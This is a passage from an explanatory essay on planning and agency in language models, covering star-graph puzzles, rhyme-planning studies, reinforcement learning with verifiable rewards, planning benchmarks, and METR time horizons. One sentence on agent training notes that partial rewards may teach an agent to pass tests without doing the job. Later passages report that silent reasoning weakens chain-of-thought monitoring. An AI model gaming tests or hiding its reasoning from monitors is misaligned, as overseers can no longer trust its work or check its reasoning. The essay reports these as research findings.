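With a window of 4, the scores at 50 are 3 for 41, 2 for 33, 1 for 76 and 0 for 58. Softmax, a standard formula, turns these scores into target weights of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and every other token gets a weight of zero. The model can reduce this loss by ranking the numbers on the correct arm above the rest, even before it gets their order right.

Zuhri and colleagues trained small transformers on four sizes of star graph. The table gives the share of new puzzles they solved.

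| Training task | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Next two tokens | 100% | 59.0% | 19.6% | 0.1% |
| Next four tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Next token and token order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The score of 0.1% is far below the 20% that a model would get by choosing an arm at random and following it, so the models in that case probably hadn't even learned to copy links reliably. Four-token prediction raised accuracy to chance on the largest graph, but only token order prediction solved it.

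### Large models and ordinary text

Zuhri and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 as large models that use multi-token prediction. The method also makes models faster, because the extra predictions serve as a draft of the next few tokens, which the model can check in a single pass. In one test of DeepSeek's version, a model with 7 billion parameters accepted about three tokens per pass. The method's adoption therefore doesn't show that developers were trying to fix planning.

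The benefits for ordinary language are less consistent. Zuhri and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on each task, then trained them further on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, next-token training scored 53.5%, four-token prediction 50.8% and token order prediction 55.6%. On the harder MATH test, next-token training came first with 21.7%, ahead of token order prediction with 20.4%. The largest gain from token order prediction, from 24.3% to 30.9%, was on trivia questions, which need little planning. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* found that multi-token objectives made models worse at predicting the next token of stories.

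Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether teacher forcing harms planning in ordinary text, and they didn't test very large models. Their closest evidence from a familiar task comes from three-digit addition, where a carry from the last digit can change the first. Models learned fastest when they wrote the answer backwards. They learned slowest with the usual order and teacher forcing, but with enough training they still learned the task.

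Bachmann and Nagarajan also suspect that the problem affects fiction. In their example, the hero's friend Bob turns traitor, then reveals that he was a double agent who failed on purpose. The author must have planned this reveal before writing the betrayal. A model in training sees the betrayal and the confession first, so it can predict the explanation without learning how to prepare for it. They conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then improvise reasons for them. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the star puzzle a "textbook adversarial example", which is fair because the puzzle was built to defeat one method of training.

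### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Ordinary language models do sometimes look ahead. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or it might have picked "rabbit" first and written towards it.

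To find out, the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model's calculations. This network breaks the model's activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept or word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

They then changed those features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. They could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", adding a "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the same change had an effect only at the line break, which is good evidence that the model stored its choice there.

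The "rabbit" features also raised the probability of the word "like", several words before the rhyme. This matters because planning requires the later word to influence the earlier ones, and a model could represent a rhyme in advance without using it to choose the words that lead up to it.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not have planned ahead in the other poems, or their tool may have missed the planning. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes. Outsiders can't repeat the study, as is the case for studies of most commercial models.

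### What happens in other models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler intervention on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference while the model read a new line. Most models then produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

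That result alone is weak evidence of planning. The intervention usually worked best on the last word of the first line, so it would also have changed the rhyme of a model that improvised the second line and looked back at that word only when it needed a rhyme. In a more convincing test, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final rhyme, then asked each model to complete what was left of the second line. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words leading up to it must have favoured it. Steered lines favoured the new rhyme to a similar degree.

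Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the stored choice at the line break, where Anthropic had found it. In the largest models of three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations there. They then replaced those activations with ones from a line with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the other models almost never did. The other models encoded the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it, and relied on the last word of the first line. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models was very large. The result shows where a model keeps the information, and doesn't rule out that the others prepare for the rhyme in some other way.

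A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, appears to improvise when given the carrot line. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which requires the number 1 near the end of the command. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test. On other tasks, and even on neighbouring tokens, the model improvised.

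Larger models seem to plan more. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model was right in more than 80% of cases that needed "an". Suppressing its features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Boosting the same kind of features in smaller models corrected many of their mistakes, so they had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

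On couplets, however, Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger Qwen models rarely planned far ahead. The models could carry a rhyme forward from the first line, but steering them to a new rhyme didn't produce wording that led up to it any better. This conflicts with Maar and colleagues' results, which also came from Qwen models. The two groups steered the models differently, and Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while they checked the wording, which could have hidden a small effect. Whichever group is right, the clearest cases of planning cover only a single line of verse or code, so they are weak evidence that a model can plan a long project.

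Training can teach a model to prepare for a rhyme but not to solve a star puzzle, probably in part because partial planning improves its predictions only for the rhyme. Expecting "rabbit" helps a model predict several earlier words slightly better, but tracing half an arm of the star doesn't help it predict the first step. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model learns it only after using up simpler ways to reduce the loss. Teacher forcing further weakens the incentive to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training supplies the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't affect the rest of the sentence.

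In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model usually has to continue from its own mistakes, and Hanna and Ameisen think this may encourage planning more. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so the Anthropic study can't show how much of the model's planning came from prediction alone. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in base models too, but stronger ones in versions trained to follow instructions. Nainani and colleagues found the same pattern in code, where the base version of Gemma-2-2B matched the instruction-trained version on tasks it could improvise but did worse on tasks that needed planning.

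## Planning by written reasoning and reinforcement learning

A model that can't find the first step of a star puzzle directly might still find it by tracing the arm back from the goal in writing before it gives the path. But training on puzzles and finished paths doesn't teach a model to write out these steps, because the training text doesn't include them. Developers mostly teach this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct answer but doesn't specify how to reach it.

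### Working on paper

Written reasoning gets a transformer past the limit on how much it can compute for a single token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says researchers call this limit depth, and compares a chain of thought to the notes a person takes while solving a hard mathematics problem. A model with 100 layers that answers at once gets 100 layers of computation in sequence. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, the last of them can depend on up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence.

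The text also stores partial results. To multiply 47 by 86, a model can write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 4,042. When it adds, it can read the exact value 3,760 from the text. It can also reread a line, find a mistake and start again, so an early error doesn't have to make the final answer wrong.

However, a written token carries much less information than the activations that produced it. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits, while the activations consist of thousands of numbers. The last layer's output can reach the first layer of the next pass only through that token.

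*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the final answer in models' activations while they reasoned. Early on, the activations held only a coarse hint of it, less reliable than the answer a model gives with no reasoning at all. On tasks that combine many steps, the answer became clear only near the end, so the models were working it out as they wrote rather than justifying an answer they already had.

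At first, users got models to reason in writing by asking them to. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised an OpenAI model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%. But a prompt can't improve the reasoning itself much. To do that, developers needed a way to tell good reasoning from bad.

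### Learning from checked answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used a reward model that imitated people's preferences. In mathematics and programming, a short program can provide the reward instead, by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against its tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also lists the validity of a proof and the score from a simulator as possible rewards. Training with such rewards suits essays and business plans less well because a program can't check them in the same way.

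Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats four steps:

1. Take a problem with a known answer.
2. Have the model write several solutions, choosing tokens at random so that the solutions differ.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
4. Adjust the parameters to make the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less so.

Most developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the last step, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It compares each solution with the others in its group. The result is the solution's advantage:

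A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R_i is the reward for solution i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the whole group. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

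The training software then raises the probability of every token in the two correct solutions and lowers the probability of every token in the other six. To keep the changes small, it maximises this quantity for each token:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The ratio r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function holds r within ε of 1. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct solution had a probability of 0.10, raising that probability above 0.12 in that round does not increase the training objective further. If the solution was wrong, lowering the probability below 0.08 has no further benefit.

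Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution becomes more probable along with the good steps. Over many problems this effect should mostly even out, since detours also appear in wrong solutions. Some developers score individual steps instead, which requires a way to judge each step.

The formula gives rare successes more weight. If only one of the eight solutions is correct, its advantage is +2.65. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get all eight wrong 92% of the time. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that this shortage of rewards is worst in subjects or styles of reasoning that are new to the model.

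Reinforcement learning also removes teacher forcing, the main cause of failure in the star puzzle. A model that starts down the wrong arm now ends at the wrong number, and the whole path receives no reward.

### DeepSeek-R1 and what followed

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company had promising results from this kind of training by mid-2023. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024 without publishing the method in detail. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its parameters and a report on the training.

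In the report's most informative experiment, DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero from its base model. It used only rewards for correct answers and for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer, with no examples of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. As training went on, the solutions grew longer, and the model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches.

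*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such behaviour as arising spontaneously, but several studies cited in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trace it to base models. Yue, Chen and colleagues also found long, self-checking solutions when they sampled a base model 2,048 times on the hardest AIME questions.

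R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest and 97.3% on MATH-500, about level with o1.

Verifiable rewards have since become the standard way to train reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra, released 20 months after R1, is still a model of this type and writes out its reasoning, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built. The problems these models solve have become much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

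### Does the training create ability or find it?

Pachocki describes reasoning training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models", which may be modesty or a literal description. If R1-Zero's base model could already solve those contest problems occasionally, reinforcement learning may only have made it do so more often.

Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

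pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 6% and the trained model 45%. With 128 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages only 50% because it still never solves the second.

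Real models behaved much like this. Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on the mathematics benchmarks with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems that a model solved at its first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

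Luck could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models solved. In GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. The pattern also held for code, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

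The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. With each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained model's success rate on its first attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's success rate within 256 attempts. By contrast, distillation trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

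*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains why training can make a model lose abilities. The model learns only from solutions it happens to write, so training mostly strengthens approaches that already work often. This can make the correct approach to another problem less likely, as with the second problem in the example. When Nguyen and colleagues concentrated training on problems the model rarely solved, pass@k improved.

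So part of the effect comes from how developers trained these models. A later experiment, Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025), ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts the researchers gave it. The starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, so it wasn't strictly a base model, but the gain still came from the reinforcement learning.

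*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses problems that yield no reward. It uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Scores rose at both 1 and 256 attempts for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because distillation from a teacher was already known to add ability.

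Much of the remaining dispute is over what counts as having an ability. Suppose a proof depends on 20 choices, and a base model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. It would write the whole proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate for each choice to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. The base model could already make each choice correctly, but no feasible number of attempts would have produced the proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a solution given an astronomical number of tries, so they limited their tests to about a thousand attempts. That limit makes their method most informative about problems a base model can nearly solve.

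The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is far outside that range. It includes the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and OpenAI credits Astra with helping to solve other long-standing problems. Nobody had written these solutions down, so the models can't have retrieved them from their training text, which refutes a crude version of the claim that language models only repeat what they have read. The solutions don't refute Yue and colleagues' claim about what a base model could write, because nobody has published the results of giving a base model such problems many times. Base models also grew larger, training improved and the software around the models changed, so we can't tell from the proofs how much reinforcement learning contributed.

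Which model is more useful depends on whether the user can check its answers. Someone with a proof checker can run a model a thousand times and keep a proof that passes, so a base model's wide range of approaches could be valuable. Someone who sampled 256 answers to a medical question would have no way to tell which is correct, and would be much better off with the model that is usually right the first time.

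### Blocks, disguised blocks and games

Some mathematics problems can be answered correctly with little planning. Researchers in automated planning have tests that require a lot of it, and language models did very badly on them for several years.

The best known planning benchmark is PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced in 2022. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, where a robot hand must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. To put the red block on the blue one, the hand may first have to move a green block off the blue one. A program runs the model's plan and checks that every move is legal and that the last one reaches the goal. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the standard problems.

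The researchers also disguised the problems by replacing words such as "stack" with unrelated ones such as "attack", without changing the rules. An ordinary planning program can solve either version in a fraction of a second, but GPT-4 solved almost none of the disguised problems. This suggested that it relied more on familiar wording than on the rules, much as it decoded ciphers better when the answer was a likely sentence.

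In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models can't plan or check their own plans. They recommended using a model to suggest plans and a separate program to verify them.

A few months later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested an early version of o1. It solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, where no earlier language model had reached 5%. It solved only about 24% of problems that needed 20 to 40 moves. Reasoning training had helped a great deal, but the model still did much worse when the words were unfamiliar or the plans were long.

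Both weaknesses had shrunk by the end of 2025. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave models harder problems from an international competition for planning programs. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the problems still lowered every tested model's score, but by less than in earlier studies.

Newer models have made a larger jump on ARC-AGI-3, whose games require a player to work out the rules as well as plan. Raschka reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8% and Astra 99.9%. A year earlier, Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Toward General-Purpose AI*, had listed the ARC-AGI tests among those on which AI still struggled with abstraction and unfamiliar problems. They suspected that AI was mainly limited by how well it coordinated specialised functions, such as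 memory and reasoning, rather than by model size. They also discussed scaling and longer reasoning as rival explanations, and Astra's result makes these more plausible.

The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date. The narrower claim that prediction training alone doesn't produce good planners has held up better, because all the models that did well on these tests had been trained with reinforcement learning and could write out their reasoning. Astra still finished fewer than half of the tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, which require hours of action as well as planning, so carrying out a long plan is harder than writing one.

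### Solving problems without writing

Even the narrower claim has become less secure in 2026, because models have become much better at reasoning without writing anything down. Researchers measure this ability by a model's no-chain-of-thought time horizon, which is the length of problem, in human working time, that the model solves half the time with written reasoning turned off. For models before Astra, the horizon was two or three minutes and doubled about once a year. Astra's was about 30 minutes on competition mathematics. At the earlier rate, going from 3 minutes to 30 would have taken more than three years.

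A model could also get such a score by having seen the problems in training, so newly invented questions are better evidence. In one set, the model is given a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and must name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Harder versions identify the city less directly. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's software recorded no reasoning tokens.

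| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a fact the model must look up before it can continue. Astra gets further than Sol, but both run out of steps on a question that a person who knew the facts could answer in a couple of minutes. Neither model could decode a short cipher without writing out its reasoning, even when given a worked example.

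One possible cause is Astra's design. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of the model uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, and that this had alarmed safety researchers. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers more than once. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice for each token. It gets 44 layers of computation from the parameters of 22, without having to write a token between the two passes.

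OpenAI hasn't confirmed the report, but Hashim reports that Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Doubling the depth seems too small a change to explain a tenfold increase in the time horizon by itself. Looping might still help more than you'd expect from a doubling of depth. An ordinary transformer that identifies the city in a late layer may already be past the layers that store facts about its airport. A second pass through the layers gives it another chance to look them up.

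The other candidate is better prediction training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how each stage of development affects reasoning without a chain of thought. It improved with some changes of architecture, and also as base models reached lower perplexity. Perplexity is the next-token loss in another form:

perplexity = e^(loss / number of tokens)

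For "The cat sat", the loss of 7.60 over three tokens gives a perplexity of 12.6, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 12.6 equally likely tokens each time. If the probability of "sat" rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the perplexity falls to 10. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence that the models with the lowest perplexity go on to do best without written reasoning.

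Next-token prediction may plausibly teach a model to reason silently, because a great deal of text gives results without the working, such as the answers at the back of a textbook. To predict these results, a model has to do the missing steps itself. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives an extreme example, a list of products and their prime factors. Once a model has used up the easier ways to improve, each further reduction in loss may therefore come partly from an extra step of silent reasoning.

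Models can thus do the same computation in their layers or in their text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model with more written reasoning can match a larger one with less. Raschka argues that a larger model would also need less written reasoning, with or without loops.

This matters for safety because people can't yet read activations nearly as well as a chain of thought. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. It found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning.

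The results also point to more planning from prediction training than earlier experiments did. The star puzzle suggested that it might teach none, and the rhyming experiments found plans that covered one line of verse. Silent reasoning improves as perplexity falls, which suggests that prediction training teaches models to combine several steps, and to combine more as their predictions improve. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that much of what reinforcement learning brings out was already in the base model.

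But the evidence is indirect. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have more varied training data, and either could be the cause. Astra was tested without written reasoning only after it had gone through reinforcement learning. The airport questions require looking up one fact after another, without choosing between alternatives, whereas planning in Blocksworld requires considering moves that turn out not to help. Competition mathematics is closer to Blocksworld in this respect, so Astra's 30 minutes is the more relevant figure, though Astra may have seen some of those problems before, too.

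draganover wants every leading developer to publish the relationship between its base models' perplexity and their time horizons without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. Anthropic has released perplexity scores but not this comparison, so outsiders can't yet tell whether Claude's silent reasoning has grown in the same way.

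## Agency: acting toward a goal over many steps

A language model can write a good plan and still fail to carry it out, as GPT-6 Astra's unfinished tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggest. Carrying out a plan requires agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by acting, observing the result and acting again. An agent has to cope with surprises along the way, like someone renovating a kitchen who opens a wall, finds that a pipe isn't where the drawings show it, and has to change the plan.

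### Four properties that can come apart

People use the word "agent" for systems that have little in common. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and draws four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. None of these requires a system to have beliefs or desires like a person's.

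Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it from 0 to 5, adapting the levels of driving automation. At level 2, a system carries out a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over at any moment. At level 4, it works alone in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. They don't consider level 5 a desirable goal unless the system is contained, reliably aligned and limited in what it can do.

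Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings, which depends on how much control it has and where it acts. Software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor affects the patient only through the doctor, while software that gives the treatment through a connected device affects the patient directly. The table shows the resulting levels of efficacy.

| Effect of the system | In a simulation | Through people | In the physical world |
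|---|---|---|---|
| Only observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A programming agent that changes a live website doesn't fit any of these columns well. The website isn't a simulation, the agent's changes reach customers without going through a person, and the agent doesn't touch any physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the table as initial guidance that will need refinement, and it needs refinement here because software agents are now the most common kind.

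They compare a goal's complexity to that of a maze, which gets harder with more steps to the exit and more choices at each junction. A goal is also more complex if it combines several aims, has constraints, or changes along the way. One rough measure they suggest is the length of the tasks a system can complete, relative to the time people need for the same tasks. The last property, generality, is the range of tasks and fields a system can handle.

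A system can have a lot of one property of agency and little of another. A thermostat runs for years without supervision, but its goal is simple and it affects only one building. A chatbot that drafts a strategy for a company merger works on a complicated goal, but the draft has no effect until a person acts on it. The same model can also have more or less of each property depending on the tools a developer gives it, so any description of a model's agency should specify the software around it.

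### One pass through the loop

Suppose a shop's website should deliver orders of £100 or more for free, but a customer who spent exactly £100 had to pay for delivery. The shop's programmer asks an agent to fix this. The agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, has already run the website's tests and found that one fails. The next pass through its loop goes like this:

1. Observe: the harness sends the model one long text with the request, a description of each tool, and a record of the work so far, including the failed test.
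2. Decide: the model writes out its reasoning. The failed test uses an order of exactly £100, so the rule may go wrong only at the boundary. The file that sets delivery charges is the place to look.
3. Call a tool: the model outputs a command in a fixed format, such as `read_file("delivery.py")`. The harness recognises the format and runs the command.
4. Read the result: the harness adds the contents of the file to the text. Line 14 makes delivery free if `total > 100`, which leaves out orders of exactly £100.
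5. Update the notes: the model writes down the cause and the remaining work, which is to change `>` to `>=` and run all the tests again.
6. Stop or continue: the bug is still there, so the harness starts another pass.

In two more passes, the model changes the line and runs the tests. Once every test succeeds, the model writes a message to the programmer without calling a tool, which signals the harness to end the run. Harnesses usually also end a run that reaches a time or token limit.

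The model's parameters don't change during the job, so any information it needs about the shop's code has to be in the text it receives. A long job can produce more text than the model can take in. The harness then has to drop older parts or replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction. If the summary leaves out a repair that the agent tried and rejected, the agent may well try it again.

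### Practice in simulated environments

Base models are trained on a great deal of text about fixing software, but most of it shows the finished repair without the mistakes made along the way. Developers therefore let models practise in simulated environments, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe as spaces with controlled boundaries whose state can often be reset. The boundaries keep an agent from deleting real files by mistake. Resetting allows many attempts from the same starting point, which a method such as GRPO can then compare.

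For the delivery bug, one round of training could work as follows:

1. Software creates eight identical copies of a small computer system that contains the website's code and the bug.
2. The model works on each copy separately, going through the loop until it stops or reaches a limit.
3. A program runs tests on each copy, including some the model hasn't seen, and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't.
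4. The training software makes the model's choices in the successful runs more probable and its choices in the failed runs less probable.

The update works as it does for mathematics problems, except that much of the text in an agent's run, such as file contents and error messages, comes from the environment. Developers normally leave that text out of the update because the model didn't generate it. The model's mistakes also carry over into later steps. If it breaks the website's login page on the third step, the page is still broken on the fourth, and only runs that repair it can earn the reward.

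Training an agent on long tasks is difficult because each run yields little feedback. An agent that takes 200 actions of 30 seconds each works for 100 minutes and then receives a single number that doesn't show which actions helped. Developers can give partial rewards, for example for each test that passes, but the agent may then learn to pass the tests without doing the job.

This sort of training also needs a program that can check whether the model succeeded. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for evidence that AI progress has sped up and found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted both fields, and software can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another test, in which models get no external tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The group suggests that recent reinforcement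 learning hasn't focused on working without tools.

### Measuring agency in hours of human work

The best-known measure of agency comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the average time of those who succeed. It then puts a model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Short tasks usually go well and long ones badly, so METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

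p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's probability of success, and s sets how steeply p(t) falls with each doubling of t. The time horizon is h, because when t = h the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%.

Suppose h is 27 hours and s is 1. A 108-hour task is four times as long, or two doublings, so the model succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e²), about 12%. On a task half as long as the horizon, the probability is 73%. The model succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of about 10 hours or less.

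The choice of curve matters a lot for long tasks. If the model instead had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour, as the formula for compounding errors assumes, it would complete the 108-hour task 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Both curves pass through 50% at 27 hours, so we can't tell from the horizon alone which is right.

A time horizon of 27 hours refers to tasks that take a person 27 hours, not to how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. An agent succeeds about half the time on tasks near its horizon, but much of that variation comes from differences between tasks rather than chance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at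 another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Short tasks do not add up to a long horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

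### From one hour to 27

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would pass 160 hours, a working month, in a little over nine months.

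Growth from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than METR's estimate, but the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, and two points give a rougher estimate than a trend. Enlarging the task set in January lowered METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). The November figure of 3.6 months is again about 109 days.

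The horizons themselves are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and METR had often guessed how long those tasks would take a person. By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November update added more long tasks, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of their human times are also estimates.

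METR and others have checked how much the analysis affects the results. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the average time of successful attempts understates the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail.

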